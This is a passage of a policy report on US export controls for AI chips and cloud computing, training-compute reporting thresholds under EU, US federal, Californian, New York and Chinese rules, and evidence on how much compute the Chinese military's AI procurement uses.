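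BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare-earth exports. It has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). For now, exporters can therefore often sell lawfully to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, although the subsidiary's ownership is a red flag.

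### The May 2025 statement on AI training

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) applied these duties to AI. It created no new prohibition but explained when BIS's existing rules might require a licence. BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training models could enable military-intelligence and weapons-of-mass-destruction uses in arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

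The difficulty for BIS was that renting out a chip does not move it anywhere. In 2009 and again in 2014, the agency had advised that providing computing power was not an export, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. The statement therefore deals with three activities connected with the rental:

1. **Supplying the hardware.** A seller may need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, if it knows that the provider will use them to train models for or on behalf of parties headquartered in those countries.
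2. **Changing the use of hardware already abroad.** The EAR treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)". A cloud provider may therefore need a licence for chips it has owned for years if it starts using them to train models for such a customer.
3. **Helping.** A US person may need a licence to provide support, or to perform any contract, service or employment, if they know that the work will or may assist such training.

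In each case, BIS's licence requirement may arise only if there is also knowledge that the model "will be used for a WMD or military-intelligence end use/user". A Chinese customer alone is not enough. The hardware includes the faster chips in 3A090.a, computers containing them and servers that BIS classifies elsewhere on its control list.

Violations can lead to civil or criminal enforcement. BIS also warned foreign companies that it might add them to the Entity List for training models that "could support" the forbidden uses, even if they had not broken the EAR. This standard is far lower than requiring knowledge, and it gives foreign cloud providers that depend on American chips good reason to worry.

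Law firms focused on how the statement affects the duty to ask. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) interprets it to mean that training models for a Chinese company is itself a red flag. The provider doesn't have to refuse the customer, but it must check the customer's description.

The statement sets no minimum amount of computing power, so a small specialised model could fall under it, but it is narrow in other ways. It covers only training, although running a finished model for an intelligence agency could still come under section 744.22. It mentions military intelligence but not ordinary military uses, such as a model that helps an infantry unit aim its artillery. Although BIS refers to all the D:5 countries, the military-intelligence provision it cites covers only some of them.

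### A cloud provider's decision

A customer from Shenzhen might ask a Japanese cloud company with 2,000 H100s to rent it 500 of them for 90 days. The customer wants to train a model that recognises objects in satellite images, and says that it will sell the model to crop insurers.

The H100 is classified under 3A090.a, and the customer, which is headquartered in China, wants to train a model. On the law firms' reading, these facts are a red flag, and the provider must make inquiries. It asks who will use the model, who is paying, where the images come from and which objects the model will learn to find. It also checks the customer, its owners and its clients against the Entity List and the Military End-User List.

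If the customer shows a contract with an insurer and a list of crops, the provider has no knowledge of a forbidden use. The May 2025 statement then does not prevent the provider from accepting the job, but the provider should keep the customer's answers in case BIS asks for them.

Suppose instead that the customer wants the model to find missile launchers and won't name its client. The provider is probably aware of a high probability that the client is military, and perhaps that it is military intelligence. Unless the provider can resolve the doubt, it should refuse or apply for a licence. An American engineer on its staff would need separate authorisation to help. The company that sold the chips would not have broken the rules if it knew nothing of the plan when it shipped them.

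Some cases are harder. If the client turned out to be an ordinary artillery brigade, which the statement doesn't mention, the provider would have to look to other provisions. Or the customer might truthfully say it is building an insurance product, download the finished model and sell a copy to the army a year later. The provider would not have known of any military use during training and would have no way of seeing the sale.

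Only the questions about use could keep this customer from getting the chips. The customer's 500 chips add up to 7.9 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule, and make up a quarter of the provider's capacity, below the 50% test. At 30% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, around 1% of the 10²⁶ at which Executive Order 14110 required a report.

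### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has set different limits for military and civilian buyers before. In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers and measured the machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to send these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or connected with weapons proliferation, but only above 7,000 MTOPS if the buyer was civilian. Very roughly, one H100 does 10,000 times as many 64-bit operations per second as a 7,000-MTOPS computer.

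For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the export rules depended on who the buyer was, and the exporter had to find out. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office, exporters had to screen buyers for military and proliferation concerns. For every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more, they also had to record the shipment date, the end use, and the name and address of the end user and each intermediary.

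Approved licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO found that the government had based the relaxation on a Stanford University study that lacked enough evidence for its claim that exports of such computers could no longer be controlled. The study also hadn't examined how countries of concern might use the computers for military purposes.

In a companion report, GAO found that officials still didn't know what computer performance particular countries would need for any military use except nuclear weapons. They had identified codebreaking, conventional weapons and military operations as other possible uses. The 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers was therefore based on little analysis.

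Screening by exporters also failed in practice. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained IBM computers through a reseller, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million. Congress had already tightened the system in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year. The act required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, so that officials could demand a licence application. It also required the Commerce Department to visit each computer after delivery.

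According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), companies notified officials of 938 proposed exports to buyers they believed were civilian. In the 1998 fiscal year, exporters shipped 390 computers that required a visit, and the department completed 104 of those visits, or 27%. It reported that all 104 were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. A further check, incomplete at the time of the report, found signs that two computers had gone to a military user.

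Almost two-thirds of the 286 unvisited computers were in China, the country that worried Congress most. According to GAO, the department explained that China had allowed no such visits before June 1998, and that some later exports fell outside the agreement the two governments reached that month. The department believed it would be futile to ask to see computers delivered before the agreement.

Even a completed visit proved little about how a computer was used. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO, said that the visits were important for detecting and deterring physical diversion but, as traditionally conducted, "do not verify computer end use". An inspector could confirm that a computer was still at a university, but not whether physicists there had used it to model weather or to work on warheads.

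The Clinton administration raised the two limits to 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, as ordinary computers reached the old ones. In 2000 it replaced them with a single limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which ended the distinction between military and civilian buyers.

This precedent is discouraging for proposals to replace an embargo with promises about use, but it doesn't settle the matter. A cloud provider today can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can cut off access at once, whereas a 1990s exporter could no longer monitor the computer after delivery. It is less clear what the provider can learn about the purpose of the computation, which depends on inspection methods rather than export law.

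### Military-civil fusion

The main objection to use-based obligations is that they assume a line between civilian and military buyers that the Chinese government is trying to erase. Steinfeld quotes the State Department's definition of military-civil fusion as the "elimination of barriers" between China's civilian research and commercial sectors and its military and defence industry. Concern about this policy contributed to the SMIC listing in 2020.

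The objection holds even if Chinese companies are honest. A commercial laboratory can buy chips sincerely intending to use them for a chatbot. Later the army may ask for a copy of the model, hire the laboratory's engineers or use its cluster, and a company that depends on the state's goodwill would find it hard to refuse. The argument for a blanket control is that no exporter could have "knowledge" of this military use when it sold the chips, because nobody had yet decided on it.

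The usual reply is that a policy of removing barriers between companies and the military is evidence that those barriers exist. Chinese companies also differ widely in how close they are to the military. A university that designs missiles poses a greater risk than a shopping site that ranks products, and a rule that treats them alike wastes officials' time on the shopping site. The knowledge standard also accounts for uncertainty, so the duty can apply before an exporter has proof that a buyer is military.

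American policy now depends on the distinction between civilian and military users. The H200 licences require the applicant to confirm that no military user is involved, and the November 2026 rule exempts data centres that provide computing power to Chinese companies only for recommending products or content. Neither provision would make sense if military-civil fusion made the two kinds of user inseparable.

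The reply is convincing about companies with known military ties, since exporters can identify them and the government can list them. It is weaker about large civilian laboratories, which have the most useful chips and models for an army to borrow and can honestly pass every check at the time of sale. A use-based duty therefore works better alongside quantity limits than in place of them, unless someone can keep checking how the chips are used after delivery. How much this matters depends on how far the Chinese military relies on such laboratories.

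### Use-based duties and blanket controls compared

| | Use-based duties | Blanket controls |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Known or probable military users, sometimes for any item subject to the EAR. They miss civilian chips and models that an army takes over later. | Every buyer in the destination, but only for chips above the threshold. |
| Evidence needed | Facts about the buyer's identity, owners and plans. To punish an exporter, BIS must show that it knew of the use or was aware of a high probability. | The chip's specifications, its destination and where the buyer has its headquarters. |
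| Cost | Exporters and cloud providers pay for screening and records. The government pays for investigations and visits. | Checks on each sale are cheap. Chipmakers lose sales, and officials must keep updating the thresholds. |
| Evasion | False end-use statements, unlisted subsidiaries, and military use that begins after delivery. | Smuggling, front companies in other countries, rented computing power, and chips designed to stay just below the threshold. |
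| Effect on civil trade | Most civilian sales continue, with delays and some refusals by cautious sellers. | Civilian buyers lose access to the best chips, or need a licence and must accept its conditions. |

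## Reporting thresholds for large training runs

A government that wants to know what developers do with their chips can require them to report their largest training runs. It must set a reporting threshold, the amount of training compute above which a developer has to notify an authority or meet other duties. The main thresholds so far are 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. A threshold based on a run's size is practical because developers reserve thousands of chips in advance, so they know roughly how large a run will be before they start it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that governments may later have to look at inference as well, or at the training that follows a model's first long run.

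### Two ways to count a run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a choice of methods. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

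The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N chips run for L seconds at a peak speed of H, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak they actually achieve.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, to try both. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, with a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the two methods give:

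- From the model: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- From the hardware: (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16% higher than the formula's. Part of the gap probably comes from chip time and computation that the formula doesn't count. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training, and chips that are waiting or repeating lost work still add to the chip-hours. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

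The hardware estimate is less certain when a developer doesn't publish its utilisation, because the figure has to be assumed. With the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed for GPT-4, the estimate for Llama falls to 3.3 × 10²⁵, and with the 50% that the Commission uses in its own examples, it rises to 5.5 × 10²⁵. All of these figures are well above the European threshold and below the American one, so the choice makes no legal difference here, though it would for a model close to a threshold.

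The Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a run that took slightly more than 10²⁵.

The first formula also works only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

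Unlike total processing performance, the Commission's count treats every operation equally, whatever its bit length. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore has to report the same number of FLOP, even though the run can finish sooner on the same chips.

### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

After the first long training run, most developers fine-tune the model on smaller, selected datasets, use reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts) and add synthetic data (model-generated text).

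These later stages can take a lot of computation. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and its developer keeps the best tenth for training. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the 1 trillion tokens kept takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer who counted only the training would leave out 77% of the total computation.

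The European Commission counts the writing, including the 90% that the developer threw away, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. Its general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. But it lets developers leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something
- training a separate model to grade answers
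- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a bigger one

The distillation exemption may matter most. A laboratory could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent model that it never sells, then use that model to train a small one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and not have to give notice of the small one. The exemption for experiments makes it harder to check reported FLOP against chip-hours later, because a laboratory can report honestly and still have used far more computing power than it reported.

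California's threshold counts compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating the data is inference and doesn't count. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, but it applied the threshold to a "training run" without explaining whether to add successive runs together.

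Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly don't have to report. In Europe, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what DeepSeek used for all of V3's training. In New York, firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models don't count as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An arms manufacturer that fine-tuned an open model to plan artillery fire would almost certainly have nothing to report under either law.

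### The American system of 2023 to 2025

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. The first came from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

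Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. About 101,000 H100s would reach that threshold at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under six weeks at 30% of its peak speed. The cluster threshold therefore gave officials a way to identify companies that could cross the threshold for training runs, whether or not they disclosed plans to do so.

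The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected the first reports through a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed to make reporting quarterly. A company planning a large run for August would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because each notice covered the next six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and seven to clarify anything still unclear. After its last large project, it would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

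BIS also proposed to count only clusters with links above 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share a building. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. New respondents would together spend an estimated 5,000 hours a year on the survey, a small burden for companies that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. BIS said American arms manufacturers would need to build these models into their products, so officials had to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might misuse them. BIS did not list finding out what foreign armies were training among its purposes, and reports from American companies would have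 been a poor source of that information.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department separately proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had 15 days to report to the department any foreign customer's work that they knew could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and disclosed the training run. Until the department set technical conditions for which models counted, the executive order's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and a large computing cluster applied.

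Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, which a later administration could use again if Congress keeps it in force. As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require developers to report a training run because of its size.

### The EU AI Act

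The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty to report a training run. A general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the first long run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of making it.

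The notice has to give the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider worked it out. The Commission doesn't ask at this stage where the chips are, who paid for the run or who will use the model. It learns more through the duties that follow, since the provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

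A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and shouldn't carry the label. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and comply with the duties while the Commission decides. The Commission won't drop the label because of safeguards, since it thinks a dangerous model with good safeguards still needs supervision. The Commission can also apply the label to smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact, which at least partly answers the complaint that developers can stay just under the threshold.

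These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

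EU legislators chose the threshold in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and national governments. The Commission has the power to change the threshold. Raising it would reduce paperwork, but for seeing what developers train, covering too many models is a smaller problem than covering too few.

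### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both use the old federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers they cover. Neither seems to require developers to report that a particular training run has started or how large it was.

In California, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the AGORA text doesn't require it to disclose training compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.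 This duty is unusual because it can reveal information about a model before its public release.

Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. State officials may pass these reports to the federal government.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With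 the NY Raise Act*. This is the closest either law comes to requiring advance notice of a training run, but the statement identifies the developer rather than the run. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and that the office will publish anonymised summaries from 2028.

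### What developers file in China

China has required AI companies to file information with the government since 2022, but its rules depend on a service's influence on the public rather than the size of a training run. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online content.

Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's name and type, where it is used and a security self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, add a government security assessment for chatbots and similar services with that kind of influence. If officials inspect a service, its provider must explain where the training data came from, how much there was, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works.

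Neither set of rules lists compute as an item or contains a FLOP threshold. The application form for language models apparently does include a question about the computing resources used in training, so Beijing may well have figures for many commercial models, but it has no duty to share them. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models that a laboratory or an army keeps for its own use.

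### The rules compared

| Measure | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | What and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, 10²³ for biological models, or a cluster of 10²⁰ per second | Developers and cluster owners, to the US government | Training plans, security, weights, test results, cluster locations; on an ongoing basis | Revoked in January 2025 |
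| BIS proposal, September 2024 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ per second | US companies and anyone in the US, to BIS | Plans for the next six months, then answers to questions; quarterly | Not final when the order was revoked |
| Cloud-customer proposal, January 2024 | A foreign customer's large run, provisionally 10²⁶ | US cloud providers, to the Commerce Department | The customer's identity and the run; within 15 days | Not final when the order was revoked |
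| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers selling or releasing a general-purpose model in the EU, to the European Commission | Compute and method of estimate; within two weeks | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report at release; incidents within 15 days; large developers' risk summaries, usually quarterly | In force |
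| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developers offering models in New York, to the public and the Department of Financial Services | Large developers' disclosure statement in advance; transparency report at release; incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese filing rules | Influence on the public; no compute threshold | Service providers, to the Cyberspace Administration | Algorithm details after launch; security assessment for generative AI | In force |

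### Military and national-security work

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, Mishcon de Reya), whether a ministry or a private company does the work. *Recital 24* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) explains that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence is subject to international law.

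The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sells it to businesses and also licenses it to a defence ministry, it still has to notify the Commission. If the ministry orders a model of the same size solely for its own use, the Commission will probably never hear of it. The exclusion and the reporting duty don't match neatly, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while the duty applies to the models inside them. Verfassungsblog also points to uncertainty about the line between national security, which the Act leaves out, and public security, such as ordinary policing, which it can cover.

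Even without the exclusion, a lot of military AI would not have to be reported. The Commission's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission gives the example of a model that only simulates weather or physical systems, which is exempt even at 10²⁴ FLOP and would still be exempt at 10²⁶ because its purpose is so narrow. The same reasoning would exempt a model that only recognises tanks in satellite images. California's law likewise covers only models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. BIS's proposal was wider. It covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold, so an American defence contractor would have had to report a very large targeting model.

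California has no general exemption for companies that work with the military, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," so developers needn't assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with their models. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security. New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law.

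These exclusions do little harm at home, because a government doesn't need a reporting law to find out what its own armed forces are training. They would matter a great deal if the United States used the existing laws as a model for what it asks of Chinese developers. An agreement copied from the EU's law would leave out military projects, so it would be useful only for what it revealed about civilian laboratories whose models the Chinese military might use.

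### Developers outside the jurisdiction

None of these laws requires a Chinese developer to report to a foreign government if it does no business in that government's country. New York's law applies to companies that make their models available in the state. BIS's proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a laboratory in Hangzhou that trained a model on its own chips for Chinese customers.

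The EU's reporting rule has the widest reach because it applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download in Europe as putting it on the market, and the lighter rules for open models don't apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. On paper, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek must therefore notify the Commission of their largest models if they release them commercially in Europe. But the notices would go to the Commission, not the US government, and would cover only models the companies had chosen to release. A developer can also avoid the duty by clearly excluding Europe from the model's distribution.

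An international agreement could extend reporting to every signatory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for such agreements and found that five included reports on the use of computing power. But China would have to consent, and would presumably want the same reports from American laboratories.

The January 2024 cloud proposal would have required the American company renting out the chips to report training runs. The US government could fine that company, so officials could have learned about a Chinese customer's run without the customer's cooperation. The proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Chinese developer could have avoided it by renting from an unconnected Malaysian company or by using its own chips.

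## How much computing power military AI needs

Most military AI is trained with far too little computing power to reach the thresholds in these laws. The main exceptions are general-purpose language models, which the Chinese military seems to get from commercial laboratories that train them for civilian customers. A government could therefore use reports on large runs to learn about models that an army might later use, but it would rarely discover a military project this way.

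### Compute by military use

Armed forces seldom publish how they train their models. Civilian systems that do similar work give a rough idea of the compute involved:

| Military use | Civilian system that does similar work | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Time on one server with eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight control | Swift, a racing drone that beat human champions | at most 10¹⁷ | Estimate from 50 minutes on one gaming card | under a minute |
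| Spotting vehicles in images | YOLOv5x, a free object detector | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Estimate from operations per image | under 3 hours |
| Transcribing intercepted speech | OpenAI's Whisper | 2 × 10²¹ | Estimate from model size and hours of audio | 10 days |
| Fast substitutes for physical simulation | Google DeepMind's GraphCast weather model | 6 × 10²¹ | Estimate from chip-hours | 1 month |
| Analysing satellite images | Meta's DINOv3 | 7 × 10²² | Estimate from chip-hours | 11 months |
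| War games and coordinating units | OpenAI Five, which beat the champions of a team computer game | 7 × 10²² | Published by OpenAI | 11 months |
| Planning aids, document analysis, hacking | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Estimate from parameters and tokens | 44 years |

The server times assume the servers run at 30% of peak speed. The comparisons are rough, especially for war games, but the gaps are so wide that a tenfold error in most rows would change little.

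Training the object-detection model YOLOv5x took an estimated 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model does about 206 billion operations to examine one image, and training on that image takes about three times as many. Its developers passed 118,000 images through it 300 times, so the total is 3 × (206 × 10⁹) × 118,000 × 300 FLOP. One run at the European threshold would use about 450,000 times as much compute.

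Models for drones and missiles have to be small. A drone must recognise a target in a fraction of a second, on a computer that shares a battery with the motors, and it can't send images to a data centre if the enemy jams its radio link. There is also less data to train these models on, because labelled pictures of tanks are much scarcer than text. Signals work can use even smaller models. Published networks that sort radio signals by type have only a few hundred thousand parameters.

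Weapons simulation can use a great deal of computation without any training. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States built for its nuclear weapons programme, would pass 10²⁶ operations in under two years at its measured speed. But a conventional simulation solves equations that physicists wrote down, so a rule about training runs would not apply to it. The export rule on supercomputers covers this case better because it depends on the machine's speed.

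Planning aids and hacking tools draw on a broad ability to read, reason and write code, which developers have mostly produced by training general models on vast amounts of text. A compute threshold is most informative for these military uses, though not for every cyber task. Cracking passwords on GPUs, for example, involves no training and mostly uses whole-number arithmetic, so it hardly adds to a count of floating-point operations (FLOP).

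### What the Chinese military has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its requests for bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They found PLA units seeking software to track objects in sonar data, recognise masked faces, predict political unrest and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

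Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. Those terms suit prototypes and small models, not training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. But the sample leaves out classified purchases, so it can't rule out a large secret project. A request also doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system.

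CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one of 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts in the same two years. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties won the most contracts. A reporting rule written for the dozen or so laboratories that train the largest models would miss nearly all of these contractors.

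The PLA turns to Chinese AI companies for language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents from three years, including requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-technology company iFlytek. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province asked for DeepSeek to be built into a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, with functions that included "intelligent penetration".

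Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement notices naming DeepSeek over about six months. They note that the procurement platform carries some 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the total. Reuters independently reviewed some of the evidence and found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, but could not verify all the tenders that Cheung and Lau's institute had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

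Cheung and Lau also read papers by PLA researchers, some of whom praise DeepSeek for running on weaker chips and needing less power. Some of what they say deserves caution, such as the claim that DeepSeek is about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has never published. One paper apparently treats DeepSeek's V3 as a compact alternative to its R1 for small drones, but both have 671 billion parameters. Other PLA researchers complained that DeepSeek's tactical advice was unstable and that tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

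### American statements about DeepSeek

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a serious national security threat and cited reporting that it operated tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. The number of chips affects how much DeepSeek can train but doesn't show whether China's military uses its models. In June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official also said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the figure.

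Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence that DeepSeek is willing to help the military, because anyone can download its main models and a contractor can install one on a military network without telling the company. Direct contact would be stronger evidence. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by two House committees, which found that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, several times. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not report what anyone discussed.

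According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), the Pentagon's annual report on China's military lists coding, answering questions for decision-makers and producing content for influence operations as PLA uses of language models. The paper also distinguishes between stated adoption, of which purchase records are evidence, and routine use, which leaves other traces, such as the style of officials' documents. This distinction applies to all the procurement studies.

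### Which chips, and how many

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises the broadest study of hardware. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a specific AI chip or similar processor. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Purchases continued after each round of export controls, although WireScreen found failed tenders and suppliers who ran short.

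In the largest contract WireScreen documented, the National University of Defense Technology ordered a cluster of 474 servers for about $55 million. If every server held eight A100s, a generous assumption at $116,000 per server, the cluster could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 months at 30% of peak speed, and 10²⁶ in nearly nine years. The university could train a model well above 10²⁴ FLOP on such a cluster without passing either threshold.

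Most known purchases are far smaller. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The count is a minimum because C4ADS found that buyers often hid Nvidia chips inside large mixed orders. Bloomberg reviewed other records and found many requests for a single eight-chip server or for rented computing power, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports a later purchase, from October 2026.

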